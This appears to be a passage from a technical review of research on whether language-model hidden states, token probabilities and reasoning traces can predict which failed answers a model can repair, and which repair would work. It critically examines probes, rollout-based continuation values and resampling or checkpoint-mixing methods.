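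But the paper's discussion mentions switches from neutral to one of the other labels, which suggests that "neutral" refers to Gemma's first answer. If so, the first label was always the same and can't have helped the probe. The probe could still have taken a shortcut. If Gemma almost always switched to "contradiction", for example, a probe could predict success by recognising true contradictions, without any information about Gemma's ability to revise. The researchers did not compare the probe with a baseline built from the labels, which would help to show whether it used such a shortcut.

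The correctability probes also failed to transfer. A probe trained on changed trivia errors scored 0.547 on the sentence pairs, and one trained on the sentence pairs scored 0.477 on trivia. A detection probe trained on the sentence pairs predicted Gemma's verdicts on trivia with an AUROC of 0.934, but one trained on trivia reached only 0.587 on the sentence pairs.

Kumaran and colleagues explain the failure by saying that fixing a trivia answer and relabelling a sentence pair draw on different knowledge. That may be right, but the probes would fail in the same way if each had learned a shortcut specific to one task. In either case, anyone using such a probe would have to collect a new set of successful and failed revisions for each kind of task.

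### Too few repairs to learn from

In programming, failed answers are easy to identify, but it may be harder to tell which revisions will succeed. In *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation*, Di Cicco (2026) gave 444 programming tasks to Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, a 4-billion-parameter model. A probe on the model's hidden state at the last token of the prompt, before it had written any code, predicted with an AUROC of 0.881 whether its first program would pass the tests.

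Longer prompts tend to describe harder tasks, and prompt length alone gave an AUROC of 0.657. Di Cicco therefore removed the part of the hidden state that prompt length could predict. For each number $h_j$ in the vector, this meant fitting a straight line to the prompt length $x$ and keeping the remainder:

$$\tilde{h}_j = h_j - (\alpha_j + \beta_j x)$$

The AUROC fell only to 0.842, so the probe relied on much more than length. It may still have relied on difficulty, because the tasks range from easy to hard and Di Cicco did not compare the probe with a baseline that included their difficulty ratings. Other features of the question can matter a lot. In one test in *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models*, log-probabilities and question features together gave an AUROC of 0.68. Adding hidden states raised it to 0.73, an increase that could be due to chance.

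Di Cicco also asked whether the hidden states change in a characteristic way before a successful repair. After each failure, Di Cicco gave the model its old program and the error output and let it try again, up to four times. The model solved only 20 of the 266 tasks it had first failed, 14 of them on the first repair. Di Cicco concludes that 14 successes are too few to estimate a direction in a space of 2,560 dimensions, and makes no claim about whether a repair signal exists.

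An earlier version of the paper did have enough repairs to look for one. In that version the model passed only 15.8% of the tasks at the first attempt, compared with 40.1% in the current version. The clean sample contained 128 successful first repairs and 108 failed ones. Di Cicco took the hidden state at the end of the repair prompt, subtracted the hidden state at the end of the original prompt to get a shift $\delta$, and compared the average shifts:

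$$v = \overline{\delta}_{\text{repair passed}} - \overline{\delta}_{\text{repair failed}}$$

The direction $v$ had a length of 9.76, compared with an average of 3.64 and a maximum of 6.58 when Di Cicco shuffled the labels 1,000 times. Two halves of the data also gave similar directions, with a cosine similarity of 0.77. Since the model had not yet started to write the repair, $v$ looked like a signal that the repair would succeed.

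But the tasks with successful repairs differed from the others in ways that were visible in the repair prompt. Their failed programs were shorter, averaging 189 tokens versus 291, and had a different mix of errors. After Di Cicco removed what could be predicted from the failed program's length, the growth of the prompt and the type of error, the length of $v$ fell to 3.72 and the similarity between halves fell to 0.14, neither of which was distinguishable from chance.

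The control shows that program lengths and error types would have provided most of the same information without looking inside the model. The original direction may still have been useful for prediction, since a short program that crashes may be easier to fix than a long one that runs and prints the wrong result. Kumaran and colleagues' probe has not been tested against an equally demanding control on the changed errors alone.

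Successful first repairs on the same 444 tasks fell from 128 to 14 between versions, which also shows how much correctability depends on the setup. The first-attempt pass rate rose at the same time, so the model could probably have easily avoided many of the earlier failures under slightly different conditions.

*The Self-Correction Illusion* reports another null result from a small sample. A probe for whether a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model would correct a mathematical error was right 57.3% of the time, the same as always guessing the more common outcome. With only 30 tasks, each presented in five ways, and vectors of 8,192 numbers, the probe could easily have missed a signal as weak as Gemma's.

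### Questions that repair and questions that break

A correctness probe might help even without a probe for correctability, if it triggered repairs at the right moments. *What Am I Missing?* (Luo, Dahan and Zhu, 2026) tested this on mathematics problems. A "student" model pauses in its reasoning and writes several questions about the current step, such as whether a fraction refers to the whole class or only the boys. A "teacher" answers one of them without revealing the solution, and the student rewrites the step. In most tests the same model is both student and teacher, so the question adds no outside knowledge.

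The probe reads the student's hidden states just before and after it writes a question, and predicts how often the student will reach the right final answer. If the lowest prediction among the sampled questions is 0.6 or less, the system intervenes with the highest-scoring question. In the appendix's figures for four models, the probe's scores correlated modestly (0.21–0.33) with eventual correctness.

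Luo and colleagues compared three ways of deciding when to intervene. The first used the probe at fixed intervals. The second, an adaptive version, intervened only if a separate model trained to grade reasoning steps also gave the step a low score. The third always intervened. The researchers counted a case as wrong if most of the student's original answers were wrong. The average changes in accuracy below, in percentage points, follow from their published breakdown.

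| When the system intervened | Share of cases wrong at first | Change in wrong cases | Change in right cases | Overall change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe and step grader | 51.4% | +7.4 | −7.4 | +0.2 |
| Probe at fixed intervals | 29.7% | +7.6 | −5.1 | −1.3 |
| Every time | 21.1% | +6.9 | −2.3 | −0.4 |

With the adaptive gate, the interventions repaired about as many answers as they broke. The gate was good at finding wrong reasoning, as about half of the cases it selected were wrong, compared with about a fifth of all cases. But the interventions helped the wrong cases it selected hardly more than wrong cases in general, and they harmed the right cases it selected about three times as much as right cases in general. The gate seems to have found problems on which the student's answer was unstable, so that a question could either correct it or make it wrong.

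The rows are not fully comparable because the researchers ran the last condition on only one of the three problem sets. Some of the movement would also have happened if the student had simply answered again, because a handful of samples will put some borderline problems in the wrong group by chance, and these tend to move back on the next try. This affects the separate figures for right and wrong cases much more than the overall change, which stayed close to zero.

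The quantity that matters for the decision is the gain from asking:

$$\Delta = P(\text{right} \mid \text{question asked and answered}) - P(\text{right} \mid \text{no question})$$

Luo and colleagues measured this gain after the fact, but their gate used only the predicted chance of success after a question. A problem with a 30% chance of success after a question therefore looks like a good candidate for help, whether its chance without the question was 10% or 50%.

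## When a chain of reasoning can no longer be rescued

A model reasoning at length can go wrong thousands of words before its answer, and everything it writes afterwards builds on the mistake. It might still reach the correct answer from there, have to return to an earlier step, or fail wherever it restarts. *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* (Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues, 2026) gives these cases measurable definitions and tests whether they can be distinguished using the model's hidden states.

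### Continuation value

A trace is the reasoning a model writes in one attempt, and a prefix is the question plus the trace up to some step. The continuation value of a prefix is the probability that the model, continuing from there, reaches the right answer:

$$V_t = P(\text{right final answer} \mid \text{question and steps } 1, \ldots, t)$$

Researchers estimate it with rollouts, letting the model continue from the prefix several times and taking the share of right answers. This requires an answer key or some other way to check the answers. Step 0 is the question alone, so $V_0$ is the success rate of a fresh attempt.

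The continuation value can fall after a mistake and rise again if the model catches it. Subhnil and colleagues therefore use the best reachable value, which is the highest continuation value at a given step or any later step of the same trace:

$$V^*_t = \max_{t' \ge t} V_{t'}$$

The paper treats a trace as unrecoverable from the first step at which $V^*_t$ is 0.1 or less. With 8 rollouts per prefix, this means no rollout from that step or any later one succeeded. With 16, one rollout per prefix can succeed. The earlier *Self-Explore* (2024), which looked for the "first pit" in a wrong solution, counted a prefix as unrecoverable only if every sampled continuation failed.

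Suppose a model solves an algebra problem in five steps and gets the wrong answer. Researchers run eight rollouts from the question and from the end of each step:

| Step | What the model does | Right answers | Rollout rate | Best reachable value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Question only | 5 of 8 | 0.625 | 0.75 |
| 1 | Sets up the equation | 6 of 8 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 2 | Makes a sign error | 0 of 8 | 0 | 0.5 |
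| 3 | Notices and fixes the sign | 4 of 8 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 4 | Drops one of two solutions | 0 of 8 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | Finishes and checks the arithmetic | 0 of 8 | 0 | 0 |

The trace becomes unrecoverable at step 4. The sign error at step 2 does not count, even though all eight rollouts failed there, because this trace later recovered from it. An older method that picks the first step with the lowest estimated value would choose step 2. In the real data, the two methods chose the same step in 15% of cases for the smaller of two models and 13% for the larger.

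### Three types of failure

A wrong trace that becomes unrecoverable partway through, like the one in the table, is a PIT. A trace that is unrecoverable from step 0 is a capability gap, and one that never becomes unrecoverable is a near miss. The algebra trace would have been a near miss if two of the eight rollouts from step 5 had succeeded, and a capability gap if every rollout from every step had failed.

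The right repair depends on the type of error. After a near miss, the model can rewrite the ending. After a PIT, it has to return to a point where it could still reach the right answer, which may mean starting over from the question. Neither repair is likely to fix a capability gap.

Subhnil and colleagues gave 35,854 hard mathematics problems to two reasoning models, Qwen3 4B and Qwen3 8B, and sampled about four traces per problem. For every wrong trace, they ran rollouts from the first few prefixes and then from every second step. The shares of PITs and near misses below are calculated from their published counts.

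| | Qwen3 4B | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong traces, out of 144,000 | 28,699 | 24,871 |
| Capability gaps | 55.6% | 53.2% |
| PITs | 39.2% | 38.2% |
| Near misses | 5.2% | 8.6% |

The term "capability gap" is too strong. The models could write up to about 16,000 tokens in their original attempts, but only 4,096 in each rollout. A problem that takes the model 10,000 tokens to solve could therefore seem unsolvable when rollouts start from the question alone.

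### What a correctness probe misses

The study's main probe, a small transformer with 15 to 17 million parameters, estimates the probability that an answer is right from hidden states at two layers, read at one token per step. On new problems it reached an AUROC of 0.81 for both models. A classifier using only eleven text features, such as the number of sentences and how often the model checked its work or backtracked, reached 0.78 for the smaller model and 0.77 for the larger. Subhnil and colleagues had decided in advance that a probe would need to beat the text classifier by 0.05 to count as using information in the hidden states, and this probe's lead was smaller than that for both models.

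They then counted an error as missed if the probe gave the answer at least a 50% chance of being right.

| Share of errors missed | Qwen3 4B | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gaps | 71.7% | 79.7% |
| PITs | 71.4% | 81.5% |
| Near misses | 49.0% | 46.6% |

The high miss rates depend on the cut-off. About 83% of the larger model's traces were right, so a calibrated probe that couldn't tell right traces from wrong ones would give every trace a 0.83 chance of being right and miss every error. A higher cut-off would catch more errors but also raise more false alarms.

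The comparison between PITs and near misses is more informative. By the probe's measure, PITs look more like right answers than near misses do, although they are further from being right. The gap is 35 percentage points for the larger model and 22 for the smaller. Adjusting for trace length, answer position, problem difficulty and the best reachable value at the start shrinks it to 12.5 and 3.7 points, so much of the gap comes from features that are visible without a probe.

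A plausible explanation for the rest is that a model's wrong answer is already fixed by the end of a PIT, whereas at the end of a near miss its answer could still be right or wrong. Tan and colleagues found a similar pattern in short factual answers, where detectors missed more of the errors that a model repeated in every sample.

A low score from this probe is weak evidence that the model could still finish correctly. Based on the published counts for the larger model, near misses make up about 21% of the errors the probe catches, compared with 9% of all errors. Capability gaps make up 48% of the errors it catches and 53% of all errors. A system that asked the model to rewrite the ending after every warning would still target the wrong kind of failure about four times out of five.

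### Other probes on the same hidden states

Whether the probe ranks PITs above near misses depends on its training. Subhnil and colleagues trained a second probe on the same hidden states, but for wrong traces its target was the rollout rate at each prefix instead of the final label. With the larger model, the first probe scored a random PIT above a random near miss 76% of the time, and the second only 40%. The probes also differed in which steps they could attend to, how they weighted the steps and how long they trained, so the change of target may not be the only cause. But the new target does favor near misses, which by definition have higher rollout rates than PITs at the end of the trace.

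A third probe, trained on rollout rates from only PITs and near misses, separated the two on new problems with an AUROC of 0.91 for both models. Subhnil and colleagues give this figure little weight because the training target already separates the types. But the probe could not have succeeded on new problems without some information in its input. A more serious weakness is the lack of a comparison with a probe that uses only the text, since length or repeated hesitation might separate the two types just as well. Using the probe also requires already knowing that the answer is wrong and that the problem is not a capability gap.

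The same probe predicted individual rollout rates with a larger average error than a rule that always predicts zero (0.123 against 0.104 for the smaller model). This comparison is somewhat unfair to the probe. If one prefix in five has a rate of 0.5 and the rest have a rate of 0, a probe that always predicts the mean rate, 0.1, has an average error of 0.16, compared with 0.10 for always predicting zero.

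Distinguishing capability gaps from PITs would help a system decide whether to try again. To tell them apart, Subhnil and colleagues used transcoders, which re-express the input to a model's MLP as a much longer list of features, only a few of which are active at once. Their classifier used a record of which features were unusually active over one wrong trace per problem. They compared it with the best of twelve baselines built from the text, the difficulty, the trace lengths and the log-probabilities.

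| AUROC, capability gaps against PITs | Qwen3 4B | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Transcoder features | 0.667 | 0.721 |
| Hidden states | 0.580 | 0.646 |
| Best baseline | 0.618 | 0.666 |

The lead over the baseline was 0.049 for the smaller model and 0.055 for the larger, so only the larger model passed the 0.05 threshold. The two leads are so close that this difference means little. Plain hidden states did worse than the baseline for both models. The transcoder result is better evidence that something inside the model distinguishes the two types, but the researchers did not test an equally long list of random features.

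The grader had also marked some right answers as errors, for instance because the model wrote "true" where the key had "yes". Removing the doubtful problems increased the classifier's lead over the baseline to 0.065 and 0.083, but mainly because the baseline got worse. The classifier's AUROC fell slightly.

### Looking for the decisive step

If a probe could find the step at which a PIT became unrecoverable, a system could delete everything from that step onwards and continue from there. The obvious rival is a rule that always picks the same relative position. In a trace with $L$ steps, counted from 0, the length rule predicts

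$$t = \text{round}\big(f \times (L-1)\big)$$

where $f$ is a fraction fitted on other traces. With $f = 0.75$ and 21 steps, it picks step 15, and Subhnil and colleagues count that as correct if the labelled step is anywhere from 13 to 17. The rule is hard to beat because traces tend to become unrecoverable late. The median point was 70% of the way through for the smaller model and 75% for the larger.

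They trained a probe to identify the step from the hidden states of the whole trace. On 2,289 new PITs from the smaller model, it was correct 46.3% of the time, compared with 46.9% for the length rule, and it was less accurate than the rule in all ten training runs. Averaging five of the probes beat the rule by 2.6 points under one training scheme and by 1.7 points under another, though the 1.7-point lead could have been due to chance. For the larger model, they tested only the probe that predicts rollout rates, which was correct 43% of the time at best, compared with 50% for the rule.

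Searching with rollouts did much better, landing within two steps of the labelled step in 80.4% of cases. But the search used the same stored rollouts that had produced the labels, so close agreement was expected. It also checked about 6.6 prefixes per trace, with four to eight rollouts each, and needed the right answer to score them. A system that already has the right answer needs the search only to prepare training data.

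The probes may have failed partly because of a fault in the data. The researchers had stored hidden states from slightly too early in the text, and for about half the traces, the state meant to represent the final step came from an earlier step. They did not repeat the tests with corrected positions. They suspect that noisy labels were a bigger problem. Their results from 8 rollouts agreed with those from a deeper set 64% of the time, and their results from 16 rollouts agreed 75% of the time. The study covered only two models, both from the same family, and only math problems.

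Noise in the rollouts also tends to push the labelled step later. Suppose the true chance of success has already fallen to 2%, and researchers run eight independent rollouts from each of ten later prefixes. There is an 80% chance that at least one of the 80 rollouts succeeds. One success in eight gives that prefix a measured success rate of 0.125, which is enough to make everything before it count as recoverable. The researchers reduced this problem by running 16 rollouts at some prefixes, but more than 80% of prefixes had only eight.

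There may often be no single decisive step. *Can Language Models Learn to Reject Their Own Bad Reasoning Steps?* (Xiong, Liu and colleagues, 2026) followed one trace in which the estimated continuation value fell from 0.89 to 0.19. The overall decline was clear, but no drop between neighbouring steps was large enough to rule out chance. The average drop was about 0.05, and detecting a change of that size reliably would take about 1,600 rollouts at each step. Across three models, 16 rollouts per step confirmed only 2–24% of the changes. When the value declines this gradually, the step at which it falls below 0.1 may be no worse than the steps before it.

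### Why a prefix may not settle the matter

Even perfect access to a model's hidden states would not always show whether a trace had become unrecoverable, because the best reachable value depends on text the model has not yet written.

Suppose two traces are identical up to step 3, where the continuation value is 0.05. In the first, the model happens to catch its mistake at step 4 and the value rises to 0.6, but a different mistake later makes the final answer wrong. In the second, the model never catches its mistake. The best reachable value at step 3 is therefore 0.6 in the first trace and 0.05 in the second. A probe that reads only the shared prefix must give both traces the same score, so it will be wrong about at least one.

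Subhnil and colleagues prove the general result. A function of the prefix can return the best reachable value exactly only if

$$\text{Var}(V^*_t \mid \text{prefix}) = 0$$

which means that every wrong trace the model might write from that prefix would have the same best reachable value. This can happen even when the outcome is uncertain, for example if every further step leaves the chance of success at 0.4 until the model writes its final answer.

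The prefix limits how likely a recovery is. If the continuation value is 0.02, it can later rise to 0.1 or more in at most a fifth of the model's continuations, because a larger share would push the overall success rate above 0.02.

The proof does not explain why the pointing probe failed, since that probe read the whole trace. But it suggests that the continuation value is a better target than the best reachable value for a system that has to decide partway through, because only the continuation value is completely determined by the model and the prefix. It may still be difficult to estimate.

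### Early errors and late losses

A model's first mistake may come long before the trace becomes unrecoverable. In *Dissecting Failure Dynamics in Large Language Model Reasoning*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied a 1.5-billion-parameter model's traces on competition mathematics. They split the traces into paragraphs and had Gemini 3 Pro judge whether each one was valid, and people checked the quality of its judgments. More than 85% of the changes from valid to invalid reasoning came in the first 30% of the trace. In 43.5% of the traces, only one paragraph was invalid.

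After the first error, the model usually continued at length, reasoning consistently from the mistake. This helps reconcile these results with the late losses in Qwen3, because a model can make an error early, keep some chance of catching it for a long time, and lose that chance only gradually. But the two experiments used different models, problems and definitions, and noise shifts the Qwen3 figures later. Nobody has yet measured both the first error and the point where the chance of correcting it is lost in the same traces.

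Zhu and colleagues also returned to the last valid paragraph before the error and sampled several new continuations. In more than 20% of the failed traces, at least one continuation reached the right answer. They infer that these failures came from the path the model took, not from missing knowledge. The experiment does not show that the valid beginning helped, because they did not compare the continuations with the same number of fresh attempts.

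The model was more uncertain at the start of an error, with its next-token probabilities more evenly spread, and Zhu and colleagues built a correction method, GUARD, on this signal. When uncertainty is unusually high at the start of a paragraph, GUARD tries three short continuations, one beginning with "Wait," and another with "Let me reconsider:". It keeps the one with the lowest average uncertainty. Late in the token budget, it also ends the reasoning if the model is about to write "Wait".

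GUARD raised a 7-billion-parameter model's average accuracy on eight benchmarks from 51.3% to 59.8%. Without its rule for ending the reasoning, accuracy was 53.0%. Most of the gain therefore depended on making the model finish in time, and the evidence that GUARD repairs early errors is much weaker.

### Going back to an earlier step

A system that can reject bad steps as the model writes them does not need to find the decisive step. Xiong and colleagues trained a small add-on to a model's network to accept or reject each new step. They labelled a step as bad only if rollouts showed with confidence that it had lowered the continuation value below a set fraction of its starting level. They left uncertain steps and everything after the bad step out of the training. When the add-on rejects a step, the unmodified model samples another from the same prefix.

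| Average accuracy on five mathematics contests | Qwen3 14B | R1-Distill-Llama 8B | gpt-oss 20B |
|---|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 54.5% | 25.1% | 56.7% |
| Rejecting steps at random | 54.5% | 20.9% | 60.3% |
| Rejecting steps with the trained add-on | 64.6% | 30.5% | 66.8% |
| Majority vote of eight attempts | 62.4% | 30.2% | 70.6% |

The add-on did about as well as the vote for two of the models. It needed only 1.2 to 1.4 times as many tokens as a single attempt, compared with 7 to 8 times for the vote. The comparison with random rejection shows that the gain did not come from resampling alone. The careful labels also mattered, because when Xiong and colleagues labelled every step below the threshold as bad, Qwen3's gain shrank from 10.1 points to 2.6. This supports the suspicion that noisy labels held back the probes in the Qwen3 experiments. These results are evidence that a model's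 network can learn to recognise steps that reduce its chance of success, but they do not show that the model was using such a signal before the extra training.

Another approach is to let the model finish and then cut the trace at a promising point. Jeon, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Inject a Turn, Not a Token*, trained a small network to choose the cut using the hidden states of a separate 0.6-billion-parameter model that reads the failed trace. The original model then continues from the cut after a new user message, "Resolve this concisely." Another small network decides which traces to correct.

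Across four models and six mathematics benchmarks, this raised average accuracy from 37.1% to 55.3%. The chosen cuts did better than random cuts or fresh attempts. To be useful, a cut only has to come early enough to leave a good chance of success, which is easier than finding the exact step where that chance was lost.

The token limit probably accounts for part of the gain. The largest improvements came from a model that often ran out of tokens before it could answer, and the new message included a request to be brief. Doubling the token limit cut the lead over the best rival method from 16.2 points to 4.9. A network trained on one model's traces worked almost as well on another's, so the signal seems to be mostly in the text.

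The placement of the interruption mattered more than its wording. When Jeon and colleagues inserted "Wait" or a full instruction into a model's own reasoning, the model succeeded about as often as with no interruption. The same words worked much better in a new user message. Adding "Wait" had helped the models in Tsui's experiments, but those models had stopped after a wrong statement, while the models Jeon and colleagues tested were in the middle of long reasoning. A reasoning trace that can't be rescued by letting the model continue may therefore still be rescued by a user message.

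Training can also change which errors a model can recover from. *Training Reasoning Models on Saturated Problems via Failure-Prefix Conditioning* (2026) describes training models to continue from the beginnings of wrong solutions and reports that this makes them better at recovering from early mistakes.

The hidden states of a failed reasoning trace may be useful even when its text is not. *When Chain-of-Thought Fails, the Solution Hides in the Hidden States* (2026) reports an experiment on school mathematics with two models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. When hidden states from a model's reasoning were copied into a run in which it answered directly, the model often reached the right answer, even if the original reasoning had failed. States from early in the reasoning led to many right answers only if the model could write more text, so some of them may have prompted new reasoning instead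 of supplying a solution.

Most individual states do not recover the answer. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), which used the same two models, an average of 17% did in Llama 3.1 8B and 28% in Qwen 2.5 7B. The researchers trained linear probes to predict which states would. This target is unusually direct for a study of repair, because each label records whether an intervention worked rather than whether the model's original answer was right.

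### Warning signs in the written reasoning

A reasoning trace can show that a model is using the wrong method, even if no sentence in it is false. *The Tell-Tale Trace* (Sourav and Balwani, 2026) tested this on SAT problems (logical formulas), some of which had no solution. A program labelled each sentence by its role, such as planning, assigning a value, checking or backtracking.

Sourav and Balwani first compared 105 wrong traces by Llama 3 8B with correct traces by Qwen3 14B on the same formulas. Llama's traces were about half as long, devoted a larger share of their sentences to checking (61% against 49%), and moved to a final answer sooner, although they covered about as much of the formula. Sourav and Balwani call this pattern premature verification collapse.

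Part of the pattern is a difference in style between the two models. Llama 3 8B's wrong traces were no longer shorter or more devoted to checking when compared with right traces by Llama 3 70B. Within a single model, the clearest difference was that wrong traces contained more backtracking than right ones.

A warning score based on these features flagged 80.2% of Llama 3 8B's wrong traces before the final answer, typically 23 sentences ahead. It flagged 78.2% for OLMo 2 13B and 35.7% for Llama 3 70B, where it usually gave no advance notice. Sourav and Balwani did not report how many right traces the score also flagged, so we can't tell whether it distinguishes wrong traces from right ones or flags nearly all of them.

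The correction experiment used formulas that have no solution. Llama 3 70B often reported finding one, apparently because it kept testing candidate values instead of looking for a contradiction. When the researchers prompted it to try again carefully, it corrected 6 of 52 such errors. With a second prompt to split the problem into cases and search each for a contradiction, it corrected 44.

A system that relied on plain retries would have classified most of these errors as ones the model could not correct. But the second prompt also said that the formula might have no solution, and the researchers did not require a valid proof. They had used an external solver to select the errors, so "no solution" was the right answer for every formula they retried. On a formula that does have a solution, the same prompt might have led the model to abandon a right answer.

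## Predicting which kind of repair would work

Llama 3 70B could correct most of its false solutions to the logical formulas, but only with the right prompt. If a failed attempt showed which repair it needed, a system could apply that repair without trying others first. Detecting the error is not enough to choose the repair. In one experiment in *LLM Reasoning as Trajectories* (2026), a predictor flagged 90 wrong solutions to school mathematics problems. Inserting text to prolong the model's reasoning corrected only 26 of them, and it made 14 correct solutions wrong that the predictor had also flagged.

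In *Failed Reasoning Traces Tell You What Is Fixable*, Islah, Abbes and colleagues (2026) looked for the missing information in the token probabilities of failed attempts. Their method doesn't use the wording of the attempts or the model's hidden states.

### Resampling and reranking

Some repairs resample from the same probabilities, while others change which token the model ranks first. Suppose a model is about to write how many days are left in March after the 3rd, and researchers have an earlier checkpoint, a copy saved before the last stage of training.

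| Next token | Final model's logit | Probability | Probability at temperature 1.5 | Earlier checkpoint's logit | Mixed logit | Mixed probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "27" (wrong) | 2.0 | 0.67 | 0.56 | 0.0 | 1.4 | 0.39 |
| "28" (right) | 1.0 | 0.24 | 0.29 | 3.0 | 1.6 | 0.48 |
| "31" (wrong) | 0.0 | 0.09 | 0.15 | 1.0 | 0.3 | 0.13 |

Raising the temperature makes "28" more likely, but no temperature can lift it above "27", because dividing all the logits by the same positive number keeps their order. Mixing in the earlier checkpoint's logits can:

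$$z_{\text{mixed}} = \alpha\, z_{\text{final}} + (1-\alpha)\, z_{\text{earlier}}$$

The table uses $\alpha = 0.7$. Let $\Delta_{\text{final}}$ be the wrong token's lead in the final model (1 here) and $\Delta_{\text{earlier}}$ the right token's lead in the earlier checkpoint (3). The right token comes out ahead if

$$\alpha < \frac{\Delta_{\text{earlier}}}{\Delta_{\text{earlier}} + \Delta_{\text{final}}}$$

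which is 0.75 in this case. At $\alpha = 0.7$, the earlier checkpoint has to favour the right token more than 2.3 times as strongly as the final model favours the wrong one. (The paper's main text gives the weight of 0.7 to the final model, but a table in its appendix gives it to the earlier checkpoint. With the weights that way round, a preference 0.43 times as strong would be enough.)

Resampling can sometimes fix a failure in which the model ranks the wrong token first, although Islah and colleagues write that it cannot. At their sampling temperature of 0.6, the model in the table would still write "28" about 15% of the time, and ten tries would include it at least once in about 81% of cases.

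An earlier checkpoint might rank the right token higher because training can make a model worse at particular problems while improving it overall. Li, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Temporal Sampling for Forgotten Reasoning in LLMs*, compared 13 fine-tuned models with the models they started from. On average, each fine-tuned model got 6–16% of the benchmark questions wrong that its starting model had got right. Some of those right answers will have been lucky guesses, especially on multiple-choice questions. But dividing 64 samples among eight checkpoints of one model, instead of taking them all from the last, raised the accuracy of a majority vote on competition problems from 13% to over 21%.

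### Five repairs and three features

Islah and colleagues trained three Qwen3 models, with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, to imitate worked solutions. They trained another 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model by reinforcement learning, with rewards for right answers. The models predicted the output of short programs, solved school mathematics problems from GSM8K, and answered graduate-level science questions from GPQA, each with four options. They normally made ten attempts per problem. The study included a problem if at least one attempt failed, so the models had already solved some of the included problems on other attempts.

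The researchers then tried five repairs:

- a plain retry
- a higher temperature at one suspicious token
- mixing in the earlier checkpoint at that token
- mixing it in at a random token
- mixing it in at every token

A token is suspicious if the final model favours it unusually strongly compared with the earlier checkpoint, and its excess is the amount above the usual level. Three features summarise the failed attempts at a problem. Spread is the share of tokens with any excess. Concentration is the largest excess divided by the average. Flexibility is how far a change in temperature would shift the probabilities at the most suspicious token. A fixed rule chooses the repair based on which feature is highest relative to other failures. If it is spread, the rule mixes at every token. If it is concentration, the rule mixes only at the most suspicious token, and if it is flexibility, the rule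 raises the temperature. If all three features are below average, the rule mixes at a random token.

### How 1,423 failures divided

Results for the repairs were available for 1,423 problems.

| Outcome | Share of problems |
|---|---|
| Retry was enough | 43% |
| Another repair did better than retry | 37% |
| No tested repair worked | 20% |

The middle row contains the problems that Islah and colleagues call Steerable-Hard, where Retry failed at least half the time and at least one other repair had a success rate at least 5 percentage points higher. The bottom row resembles the capability gaps in long reasoning traces, and it too depends on the methods tried. These models are small, and a larger one could probably solve many of the same problems.

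Many problems may be in the middle row by chance, because the success rates come from only about ten attempts per repair. If all five repairs had the same 20% chance of success on a problem, at least one of the four alternatives would still be ahead of retry about 70% of the time after ten attempts each, and the problem would count as Steerable-Hard. Across problems selected this way, an alternative picked at random would appear to beat retry by about 7 points, even though the repairs are equally good.

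Some failures also had little to do with reasoning. In one of the paper's examples, the model worked out a program's output correctly, but the grader rejected the answer because it began with "Return value:". Mixing in the earlier checkpoint led to an accepted answer, which counted as a repair.

### Where retrying pays

The three features helped predict where a retry would succeed. Islah and colleagues used them to sort the failures into four groups. Retrying fixed 39.6% of the failures in the group they call "geo-local rank misrouting" with three tries and 21.6% with one. In the group they call "unresolved", it fixed 65.1% with three tries and 48.3% with one.

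Much of this gap may come from the mix of tasks. About 80% of the problems in the first group were GPQA questions put to two of the smaller models, while the second group contained many school mathematics and programming problems. Three random guesses at a GPQA question would succeed more than 39.6% of the time, so the models must often have repeated a wrong option or reached the limit of 2,048 tokens without choosing one. A system given only the model and the task might have predicted the gap almost as well. It is fairer to compare the groups within one model and one task. For the 1.7-billion-parameter imitation-trained model on the programming problems, retry rescued 67.6% of the unresolved group and 52.9% of the misrouting group, but the misrouting group had only 17 problems.

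Resampling also helped with the misrouting failures. When that model had 64 tries at a slightly higher temperature, at least one try was right for 70.6% of the 17 failures, compared with the 52.9% rescued by choosing a repair for each group and trying it three times. The 64 tries used about 16 times as much computation, so the case for choosing a repair is that it saves computation.

### Choosing the repair

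On the Steerable-Hard problems, the success rate per attempt was 28.5% with the fixed rule and 16.3% with retry.

| How to choose the repair | Success on Steerable-Hard problems | Change from retry, all failures |
|---|---|---|
| Always retry | 16.3% | 0 |
| Always mix at every token | 28.5% | −2.0 points |
| Use the three features | 28.5% | 0.0 points |
| Pick the best for each problem afterwards | 46.8% | +14.2 points |

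Most of the 12.2-point gain came from how the group was defined. A problem was included only if a repair beat retrying, so a rule that never retries had an advantage from the start. Choosing at random among the three repairs gained 10.2 points, and using the features added only about two more. Over all failures, the feature-based rule did better than mixing at every token, which lowered success. But it only matched retrying, because it did 7.2 points worse than retrying on the 63% of problems outside the group.

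To benefit from the rule, a system would have to recognise Steerable-Hard problems in advance. Islah and colleagues tried several scores for identifying them. When they flagged the top 37% of failures, at most about 55% of the flagged problems were Steerable-Hard, compared with 37% for a random choice. Using any of these scores as a filter did not improve the overall result.

The features also failed to identify the best repair for an individual problem. On 507 problems with a clear winner, always guessing "retry" was right 50.5% of the time, and a classifier using the three features was right 50.1% of the time. Predictions based only on the model and the task were right 54.4% of the time. The features may help a developer choose one repair for a whole class of problems, but they can't help a user choose a repair for a single failure.

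The last row of the table suggests that much better choices exist, but it overstates how much better. It takes the highest of five noisy success rates after the fact, and the highest rate reflects luck as well as how suitable the repair was.

### Doubts about the mechanism

If mixing works by correcting a decisive token, it should matter which token the system changes. *Reasoning Can Be Restored by Correcting a Few Decision Tokens* (2026) gives some reason to expect this, because it found that a base model and a stronger reasoning model disagreed mostly at a few early tokens, and that large disagreements predicted failure. Yet on the Steerable-Hard problems of the Qwen3 models, mixing at a random token did 6.9 points better than mixing at the suspicious one. For another family of models, mixing at the suspicious token did 11.4 points better.

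Islah and colleagues also found that mixing had changed the top-ranked token in 93–99% of the successful repairs, which they take as support for their account. But mixing had changed it in at least 95% of the failed repairs too, so the change doesn't explain why some repairs worked.

Mixing in the earlier checkpoint may help because it is a second model with different errors, not because it is an earlier version of the same model. In a test on 77 programming problems, mixing in a model from an older Qwen family rescued 50.6%, compared with 50.0% for the checkpoint. A second model with different errors also helped when Tan and colleagues used one model's hidden states to check another's answers.

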